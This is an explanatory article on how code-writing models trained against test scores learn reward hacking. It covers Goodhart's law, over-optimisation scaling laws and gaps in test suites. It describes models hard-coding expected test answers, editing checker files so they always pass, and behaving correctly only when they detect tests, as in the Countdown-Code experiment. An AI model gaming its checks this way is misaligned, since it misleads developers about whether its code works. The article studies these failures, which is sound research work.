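# How code-writing AI learns to satisfy its scorer, and the case for training it on several kinds of evaluation

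## How code-writing models are trained against a score

Large language models first learn to write code by imitation. Training adjusts their internal numbers, called weights, until they are good at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of existing text and programs. A model at this stage produces plausible code, but nothing in the procedure favours code that works. Developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks, a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

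A developer wants code that is correct, secure and easy to maintain, but nobody can measure that directly. The score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as whether the program passes some tests. A proxy may match the developer's goal only loosely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program may satisfy its functional requirements and still expose a security flaw, or behave correctly and still be slow or hard to understand.

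### One round of training

Each round of training begins with a task, such as a bug report and the repository (the project's folder of source code) it concerns. The model being trained, called the policy, makes several separate attempts at the task. It picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is the full record of commands run, files read and edited, and the final program. A verifier, which is anything that decides whether an output is acceptable, then gives each trajectory a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

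The update depends on how each attempt did relative to the others. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, set out the formula behind a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Attempt *i* gets an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where rᵢ is its reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens (word fragments) of the passing trajectories more likely and those of the failing trajectories less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

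The basic method assigns one number to the whole trajectory. If a passing attempt contains a shortcut, training reinforces the shortcut as much as the good work around it. When all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

Commercial runs do this on a large scale. In Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), each training step covers 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 trajectories and 3 billion tokens. Coding accounts for 68% of the tasks. The software discards a task's attempts if they all pass or all fail. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger of its two models, with 43.8% going to generating attempts, 43.5% to updating the weights and 12.7% to grading. Over the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

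### Picking the best of several attempts

Developers can also use a score to choose what users receive, without training the model on it. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n candidates, and the developer scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one.

How much this helps depends on the scorer. *LatentSift* (2026), a study of more efficient ways to check coding agents, measures this with Best@K and Pass@K. Best@K is the percentage of tasks solved by the candidate that the scorer picks out of K. Pass@K is the percentage that a perfect scorer would reach with the same candidates, so the difference between the two is the percentage of tasks lost to the scorer's mistakes. On long office-style tasks, *VeriHarness* (2026) found only modest gains from having a model judge the candidates or from taking a majority vote. A more elaborate checking procedure scored a little over 4 points higher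 than the average single attempt.

Selecting among a model's attempts by their test results multiplies the scorer's mistakes along with its successes. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are correct, 5% are defective but pass the tests, and 75% fail. If the model writes 16 independent candidates, at least one passes 99% of the time. Picking at random among those that pass gives the user a correct program about 79% of the time, up from 20% with a single attempt, and a defective one about 20% of the time, up from 5%.

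A bad pick affects only that one answer, because the model itself does not change. But reinforcement learning updates the model's weights based on the verifier's verdicts, so a habit that earned reward on one task can reappear on others, including tasks that nobody checks.

### Four kinds of scorer

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the candidate on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a teaching version of the whole reward in under thirty lines of Python. The code saves the candidate and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second time limit, and returns 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. The result reflects only the candidate's behaviour on the inputs the tests try. Running a small suite takes very little computation, though a suite for a large repository can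 take a lot, and Masud and colleagues recommend tests as the main reward wherever the code can run. Writing good tests takes much of the effort. For *MiMo-V2.6*, where a task came with a known fix, engineers required the tests for the bug to fail before the fix and pass after it, with the same result in eight reruns.

A reward model is a second neural network, trained to predict human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Training then fits a scoring function r so that the probability of a person preferring output *a* to output *b* is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. If *a* scores one point higher than *b*, the predicted chance that a person would choose *a* is 73%. The network typically scores the text of the output without running it, so it can respond to qualities that tests miss, such as readability.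 People make the comparisons at the start, and each later score takes only a quick computation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the weakness is that a reward model compresses many different, context-dependent judgements into a single number, which may reflect an authoritative tone or tidy formatting as much as substance.

An AI judge is a language model instructed to score outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). It can consider only what engineers give it. The grader for most coding tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* has a folder containing the task description, the repository, every submitted patch (the proposed change to the code) and the test outputs, and it can run further tests. It ranks the passing solutions on criteria such as precision, needless changes and fit with the project's conventions. A judge needs no fresh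 human labels, but every verdict takes computing time, and Wang and colleagues warn that the judge's blind spots and biases pass into the reward.

A human reviewer can judge a proposed change against what the project needs, including needs that nobody wrote down, but this is slow. At five minutes per trajectory, reviewing one training step of the size Xiaomi used would take about 2,090 hours, roughly a working year for one person. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general problem that people cannot examine every training example closely, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain but track the goal less well. Human judgement therefore tends to enter training indirectly, through the labels behind a reward model or the wording of a rubric.

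### False passes and false rejections

Any of these scorers can err in either direction. A false pass is an incorrect output that the verifier accepts, and a false rejection is a correct output that it rejects. Many papers call these "false positives" and "false negatives". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-pass rate as the fraction of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection rate as the fraction of correct outputs that it rejects.

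When a task is hard, a large share of the programs a verifier rewards can be wrong even if its false-pass rate is low. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, a verifier with a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-rejection rate of 10% accepts 90 correct programs and 45 defective ones, so a third of the programs it rewards are wrong.

With tests, a pass carries less information than it seems to. Failing a check is evidence of a fault, whereas passing shows only that none of the checked faults turned up, a distinction on which *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds its training method. A very small task is enough to show the difference. The policy must write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order, with repeated values kept. Three tests check the function, and the policy can read them. Here are three programs it might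 write:

```python
# Version A
def sort_list(xs):
    return sorted(xs)

# Version B
def sort_list(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))

# Version C
def sort_list(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
               (10, -4, 7, 0): [-4, 0, 7, 10],
               (): []}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), xs)
```

Version A calls Python's built-in sorting function and is correct. Version B first converts the list to a set, which keeps only one copy of each value, so it drops duplicates. Version C looks up stored answers to the three test inputs and returns any other list unchanged.

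| Input | In the tests? | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | yes | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [10, -4, 7, 0] | yes | [-4, 0, 7, 10] | [-4, 0, 7, 10] | [-4, 0, 7, 10] |
| [] | yes | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 4] | no | [4, 5] | [4, 5] | [5, 4] (wrong) |
| [2, 1, 2] | no | [1, 2, 2] | [1, 2] (wrong) | [2, 1, 2] (wrong) |

All three score 100%. If they are in a group with some failing attempts, they get the same positive advantage, and the update pushes the policy towards all three. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false passes. More attempts do not average the error away, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) emphasises that the error persists, and cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, which found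 that 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

Versions B and C need different fixes. B has an ordinary bug that the tests happen to miss, while C passes only because the policy could copy the expected answers. Hiding the tests from the policy would prevent C but not B. A test with a repeated value, such as [2, 1, 2], would catch both until the policy could read that test too and store its answer. A person or an AI judge reading the code would probably notice the stored answers in C at once but could easily miss the word "set" in B.

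Stricter tests bring the opposite risk of rejecting correct code. For example, a test would reject version A if it required a particular error message for non-numeric input, which the task never mentioned. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a check for both kinds of mistake before training. A coding agent attempted each task four times. A second agent then read the task, the tests, the reference solution and all four trajectories, judged for itself which attempts had succeeded, and flagged every case where it disagreed with the reward.

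### Where the terms come from

The underlying idea comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in a 1997 article on the auditing of universities.

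Amodei and colleagues helped bring the idea into AI safety in 2016, when they listed reward hacking among five practical research problems. In one of their examples, an office-cleaning robot is rewarded for how much bleach it uses. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, but this one might pour the bleach down the drain. They suggested that a combination of several rewards may be harder to hack, though some bad behaviour might still score well on all of them.

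Specification gaming is closely related to reward hacking, which is the older term. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and collected about 60 cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected score on the proxy while lowering it on the true objective.

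Writers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" inconsistently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats them as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploiting rewards during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation. The paper uses "deployment-time specification gaming" for what a model does after training. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the difference has practical consequences. A model may cheat on a task in use even if no faulty reward taught it to, and then fixing the training tests would not be enough. A faulty reward may also teach a habit such as flattery, which involves no cheating on a stated task. "Proxy gaming" is a convenient name for all of these behaviors, which raise a proxy's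 score, in training or afterwards, without delivering the quality the proxy stands for.

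## Why pushing harder on a proxy makes it fail

A scorer that separates good programs from bad ones in ordinary use can stop doing so once a developer selects or trains hard against it. Researchers call the strength of that selection or training optimisation pressure, and measure it, for example, by the number of candidates compared or by how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Goodhart's law predicts this failure but doesn't explain how it happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

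### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the proxy. Picking the highest score favours good candidates, but it also favours candidates whose scores were raised by error. Suppose a developer times ten versions of a program once each and keeps the fastest. The winner is probably fast, but it probably also ran when the machine was less busy, so a second timing will usually be slower. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental type, and unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

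In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Ordinary code with error handling tends to be more reliable, so a reward model might learn to reward error handling. Strong optimisation could then produce programs that wrap every line in an error handler and hide failures the user needs to see. Sometimes this happens because the learned relationship was only an approximation that fitted the observed range. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

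Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, projects whose tests run a large share of the code may have fewer bugs because careful teams both write many tests and review their work. Rewarding the share of code run can produce tests that run every line but check nothing. The crudest version is to tamper with the metric directly, for instance by editing a test file so that it always passes.

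In adversarial Goodhart, another agent uses its knowledge of the measure to pursue its own goals. A contractor who earns a fee for every bug fixed can plant bugs and then fix them. A coding model with an aim its developers did not intend could write software that behaves properly only when it detects a test environment. Such an agent uses the other mechanisms, for example by searching for extreme cases where the proxy is wrong.

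### A noisy scorer in numbers

To calculate the regressional case, let a program's true quality Q and the scoring error E be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is S = Q + E.

The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so choosing with a perfect scorer would give a program of quality 2.51 on average. The noisy score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is quality, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.77.

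*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the expected share of quality in a high score is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)), where Var(Q) and Var(E) are the variances (squared standard deviations) of quality and error. If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, the share drops to a fifth and the winner's expected quality drops to 1.12.

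A second scorer with independent error would give an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, because its error did not affect which candidate won. Developers therefore keep a held-out signal, an evaluation they never use as a training reward.

More selection still helps in this example, since the best of 10,000 has an expected quality of 2.72, well above 1.77. When error is normal and independent, the score overstates quality by more as selection increases, but expected quality never falls. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula, so the declines in their experiments must have another cause.

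### When the error has heavy tails

One possible cause is an occasional enormous error. Suppose the score is a measured speed-up, and it equals true quality for 999 programs in 1,000. The remaining program, which is of average quality, breaks the timer and receives a random bonus between 1,000 and 1,000,000 points. The table gives the expected quality of the top-scoring program.

| Candidates compared | Perfect scorer | Normal error | Rare, enormous error |
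|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The chance that at least one candidate breaks the timer is about 10% with 100 candidates, but it is almost certain with 10,000. The program with the largest bonus then gets selected regardless of its quality, so selection no longer has any benefit. Yet a developer who checked 100 random scores would most likely find no mistakes, and with up to 100 candidates, this scorer outperforms the one with normal error.

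A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses tail weight to distinguish weak and strong forms of the law. If the error is normally distributed, only a very weak form appears. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality's, the strong form appears, and among the top scores, higher scores go with lower quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of candidates above a score threshold falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises.

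### Measuring how far training has moved a model

Training has no count of candidates, so researchers usually measure optimisation pressure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy P and its starting point P₀,

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / P₀(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. For each output, the logarithm reflects how many times more likely training has made it, and the formula averages this over what the trained policy writes. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If training raises the frequency of some shortcut from 1% to 96% of attempts, the divergence is at least 0.96 · log(0.96/0.01) + 0.04 · log(0.04/0.99), or about 4.25 nats.

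Best-of-n selection also produces a divergence, because picking the highest-scoring output changes the distribution of outputs that users receive. The divergence equals log n − (n−1)/n. Let u be the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. Selection makes that output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and the logarithm of this factor is log n + (n−1)·log u. Among selected outputs, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is 3.6 nats for the best of 100. For the best of 190 it is 4.25 nats, the same as for the shortcut above. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie, so it overstates the divergence when the score is only pass or fail.

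Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the policy close to the kind of output on which the scorer is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely when the scorer's error is heavy-tailed. The policy can then reach a huge average score while its true quality barely changes. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is about 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Producing errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs gives the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0024 nats. If the error were standard normal, a 10-point gain would require at least 50 nats.

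The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and ran an automated search for high-scoring nonsense. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The search found nothing worth exploiting, because a policy that used its best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence.

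A bounded reward, such as the basic test-suite reward of 0 or 1, rules out this failure because a program that cheats the tests cannot score higher than an honest program that passes. But cheating still scores higher than an honest attempt that fails, so the model has plenty to gain from it on tasks it finds hard. An unbounded reward, such as raw speed, carries both risks.

### The over-optimisation curves

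The standard measurements of how true quality rises and falls as a policy is optimised against a proxy come from experiments that Gao and colleagues ran in 2022 on models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

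The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets the strength of the decline, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

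The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. This corresponds to picking the best of about 147 candidates, and the gain is 1.0. At d = 3, or about 22,000 candidates, the gain falls to 0.75, the same as at d = 1, or about six candidates.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak gain is 1.36, at d ≈ 2.72 (d² ≈ 7.4 nats). The gain returns to zero at about 55 nats.

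In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation pressure. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely above chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar point, so the same divergence represents different amounts of pressure under the two methods. A KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, as ending the run early would have done, but did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence.

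Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that it could break the trends they found. The gold model's judgements are also perfectly consistent, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what human labellers mark as better and what people need.

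### What later work confirms and revises

The reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure true quality. The formula's typical error in fitting these win rates was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

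The explanation of the decline has changed more. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit. Their tests suggested that reward models do have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues had observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved points may also make an answer worse. They give an example in which light-tailed error causes failure because it depends on quality. Quality is standard normal, and the scorer is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But as the score threshold for selection rises, a growing share of the selected outputs are middling ones with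 large positive errors, and the average quality of the selected outputs falls to zero.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the reward model, K the KL divergence allowed, σ the standard deviation of true quality and p the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

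σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the braces is a separate limit on the gain. Even with a perfect scorer, K nats of divergence can yield a gain of at most σ√(2K). For the best of 100 that limit is 2.69, and the perfect scorer in the earlier example reached 2.51. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

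To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, on prompts that included code and mathematics. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score over selections of up to 8,192 candidates. The √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. These results support the slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing outputs, and nobody has yet tested the rule by training a policy or with human preferences.

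None of these studies used a test suite as the proxy. A test suite may not produce a smooth curve, because one loophole can immediately turn a failing program into a passing one. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement-learning experiments in which true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### What the unhackability theorem proves

A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to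 have those two cleaned.

Even the safe case fails once policies can act randomly. For example, a policy that cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 1. A policy that cleans the attic with 90% probability, and otherwise cleans nothing, gets an expected 0.9 on both. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

The theorem generalises this to any set of policies that includes all the random ones. An unhackable proxy must then either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. The same holds when only policies with close to the maximum proxy score are considered. A language model samples its words at random, so the theorem covers it. No test suite or reward model is likely to rank all possible policies exactly as its developers would.

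The theorem concerns only whether a harmful change of policy exists, not whether training would make that change or how much quality would be lost. The definition counts a negligible loss the same as a disastrous one. It also counts disagreements that hardly matter in practice, such as when a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike.

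*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. In the best-of-n example with its peak at d = 2, true quality starts to fall at 4 nats but does not drop below its starting level until 16 nats. Between those points, the two definitions classify the policy differently. The newer definition makes some guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward functions are not hackable in this sense, though a policy can meet that guarantee and still lose much of the improvement it gained earlier in training.

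### The geometry of the decline, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward often rises before it falls. The paper represents a policy as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's shows how much the two rewards differ. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

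A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose a policy puts effort x into handling general inputs and effort y into satisfying the visible tests, where x + y cannot exceed 1. The true reward is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y, so their gradients are about 37° apart. Training starts at x = y = 0.1.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
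| Reaches the effort limit | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

While there is effort to spare, both kinds of work increase and both rewards rise. Once all the effort is in use, training can raise the proxy only by taking effort away from general inputs. In larger problems, the path of training may meet many limits and turn at each one, and true reward may start to fall at any of these turns. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

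The same geometry gives a stopping rule. At each step, the developer divides the proxy's increase by the distance the policy moved, and stops training when the result falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector. The angle θ is the largest by which the proxy could differ from the true reward. In the example, the proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance at first and by 0.71 along the limit. The threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34, so the rule stops training at the turn.

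Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on small artificial problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, true reward declined in 19.3% of experiments. With it, true reward never declined, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could begin to fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising.

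For a large language model, nobody can compute these coordinates exactly, and θ has to be estimated from some independent judgement of quality. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. A rougher method is to stop training when a held-out signal starts to fall. This doesn't require θ, but the held-out signal must detect the kind of failure that the training signal misses.

### Is gaming inevitable?

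Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", since every scorer simplifies the goal. Part of this is true almost by definition, because if we select outputs by a noisy score, their scores will overstate their quality. The stronger claim, that the policy will learn to exploit the scorer at the expense of real quality, needs several further assumptions.

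Pushing harder on a proxy makes it fail only if the proxy disagrees with the goal somewhere and the policy can find the disagreement. The unhackability theorem makes the first condition a safe assumption for most software. As for the second, reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy tries, so the policy won't learn a shortcut that never appears in its attempts. But large runs make even rare shortcuts likely to appear. At 25,000 attempts per training step, the scale of Xiaomi's run, a shortcut that occurs once in a million attempts has a 92% chance of appearing within 100 steps.

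Training reinforces a shortcut only if it scores higher than other attempts at the same task. Under GRPO, if one attempt out of 16 passes by cheating and the others fail, the cheating attempt receives an advantage of about +3.9. If the other 15 pass honestly, every advantage is zero and the update does not favour cheating. Training therefore favours cheating most strongly on tasks that the policy cannot yet solve.

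Finally, the run must last long enough, and the scorer must stay the same throughout. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the reward model with a freshly trained one in each of k equal stages would add βd·log k to the final gold score. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that every stage behaves like the first.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in a finite training run with a known loophole. A model must combine a given set of numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, but it can also edit the file that checks the answer. The proxy is passing the check. The true reward is whether the arithmetic is right, which the researchers can calculate exactly but never use in training.

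In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning began without prior fine-tuning. The others got better at the puzzle, even though the loophole was open throughout. The researchers then repeated the training on the models that had not cheated, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Some of them then learned to exploit the loophole within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

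These results show that models do not inevitably exploit a loophole during a run of limited length, at least at this model size. Changing only the starting policy was enough to change the outcome, with the same tests and loophole in both conditions. A run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe to reuse with another model, or with the same model after further fine-tuning.

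## How programs pass tests without solving the task

Version B of the sorting function passed its tests because they missed a bug, while version C passed by exploiting the test set-up. Better tests help catch bugs like B's, but they do little against an agent that can edit the tests or find the solution in a neighbouring folder.

### Tests that miss defects

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how many wrong programs passed HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. One task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program found the common elements, sorted them, and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. The benchmark's tests did not expose the mistake because Python happens to return a small set of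 very low numbers in ascending order. But when both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program returns [8, 1, 6].

To find such inputs automatically, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs to each task, then generated many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They ran each candidate program alongside a reference solution and rejected it if the outputs differed. The new suite, HumanEval+, averaged 764 tests per task, about 80 times as many as the original. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass rate was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts were counted. Two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the new ones.

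Which tests a suite includes matters more than how many it has. Liu and colleagues also built a reduced suite of about 16 tests per task that caught nearly as many wrong programs as the full one. They chose tests that together ran every branch that the full suite ran, rejected the wrong programs other models had written, and caught planted bugs. The last criterion comes from mutation testing, in which engineers make a small change to a correct program, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and see whether any test fails. Catching planted bugs is stronger evidence of a good suite than running every line, because tests can run every line without checking any of the results.

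To test whether such gaps harm a model trained on them, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two training runs that differed only in the tests. Both used the same 250 short Python tasks and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One run rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per task. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set confirmed a bug in 48% of them. The larger set may have been wrong about some of the rest.

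Yet after 400 steps, the model trained on the stronger tests was only 0.2 points ahead on new tasks, and the statistical upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points. The share of false passes didn't grow either. It settled at its long-run level within the first few steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The model seems to have kept making its ordinary mistakes during training and received reward for some of them, without learning to look for gaps in the tests. The models were small and the tasks short, so a longer run on larger programs could turn out differently.

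Before training, the researcher also sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The check takes little compute, and a developer could use it to decide which test suites to repair first.

### Tests that do not match the instruction

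More tests don't help if they check something other than what the instruction asks for. Liu and colleagues found that many benchmark task descriptions were too vague to specify what a program should do with negative numbers, for instance. They also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, so tests that compare a program's output with the reference solution's can reject correct programs.

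The problem is worse for tasks drawn from real projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen developers build training tasks from changes that programmers made on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pipeline separates each change into a fix and its tests, and confirms that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. This check shows that the tests can detect that particular fix, but not that the instruction gives enough information to pass them. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to a private chat. Some tests checked an unrelated function, and others expected output that contained the original programmer's typing errors. In that last case, a model that spells the word correctly fails, and it can earn the reward only by guessing or copying the error.

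To remove such tasks, the Qwen team built a quality judge, an AI agent that can explore the repository, run commands and read the tests. It judges whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for. The team runs it several times on each task and takes the majority vote. The table compares three versions of the judge with human annotators' labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 100 for perfect agreement.

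| What the judge receives | Instruction clarity | Fit between instruction and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task, repository and tests | 93.83 | 75.00 |
| The same, plus worked examples | 92.31 | 78.72 |
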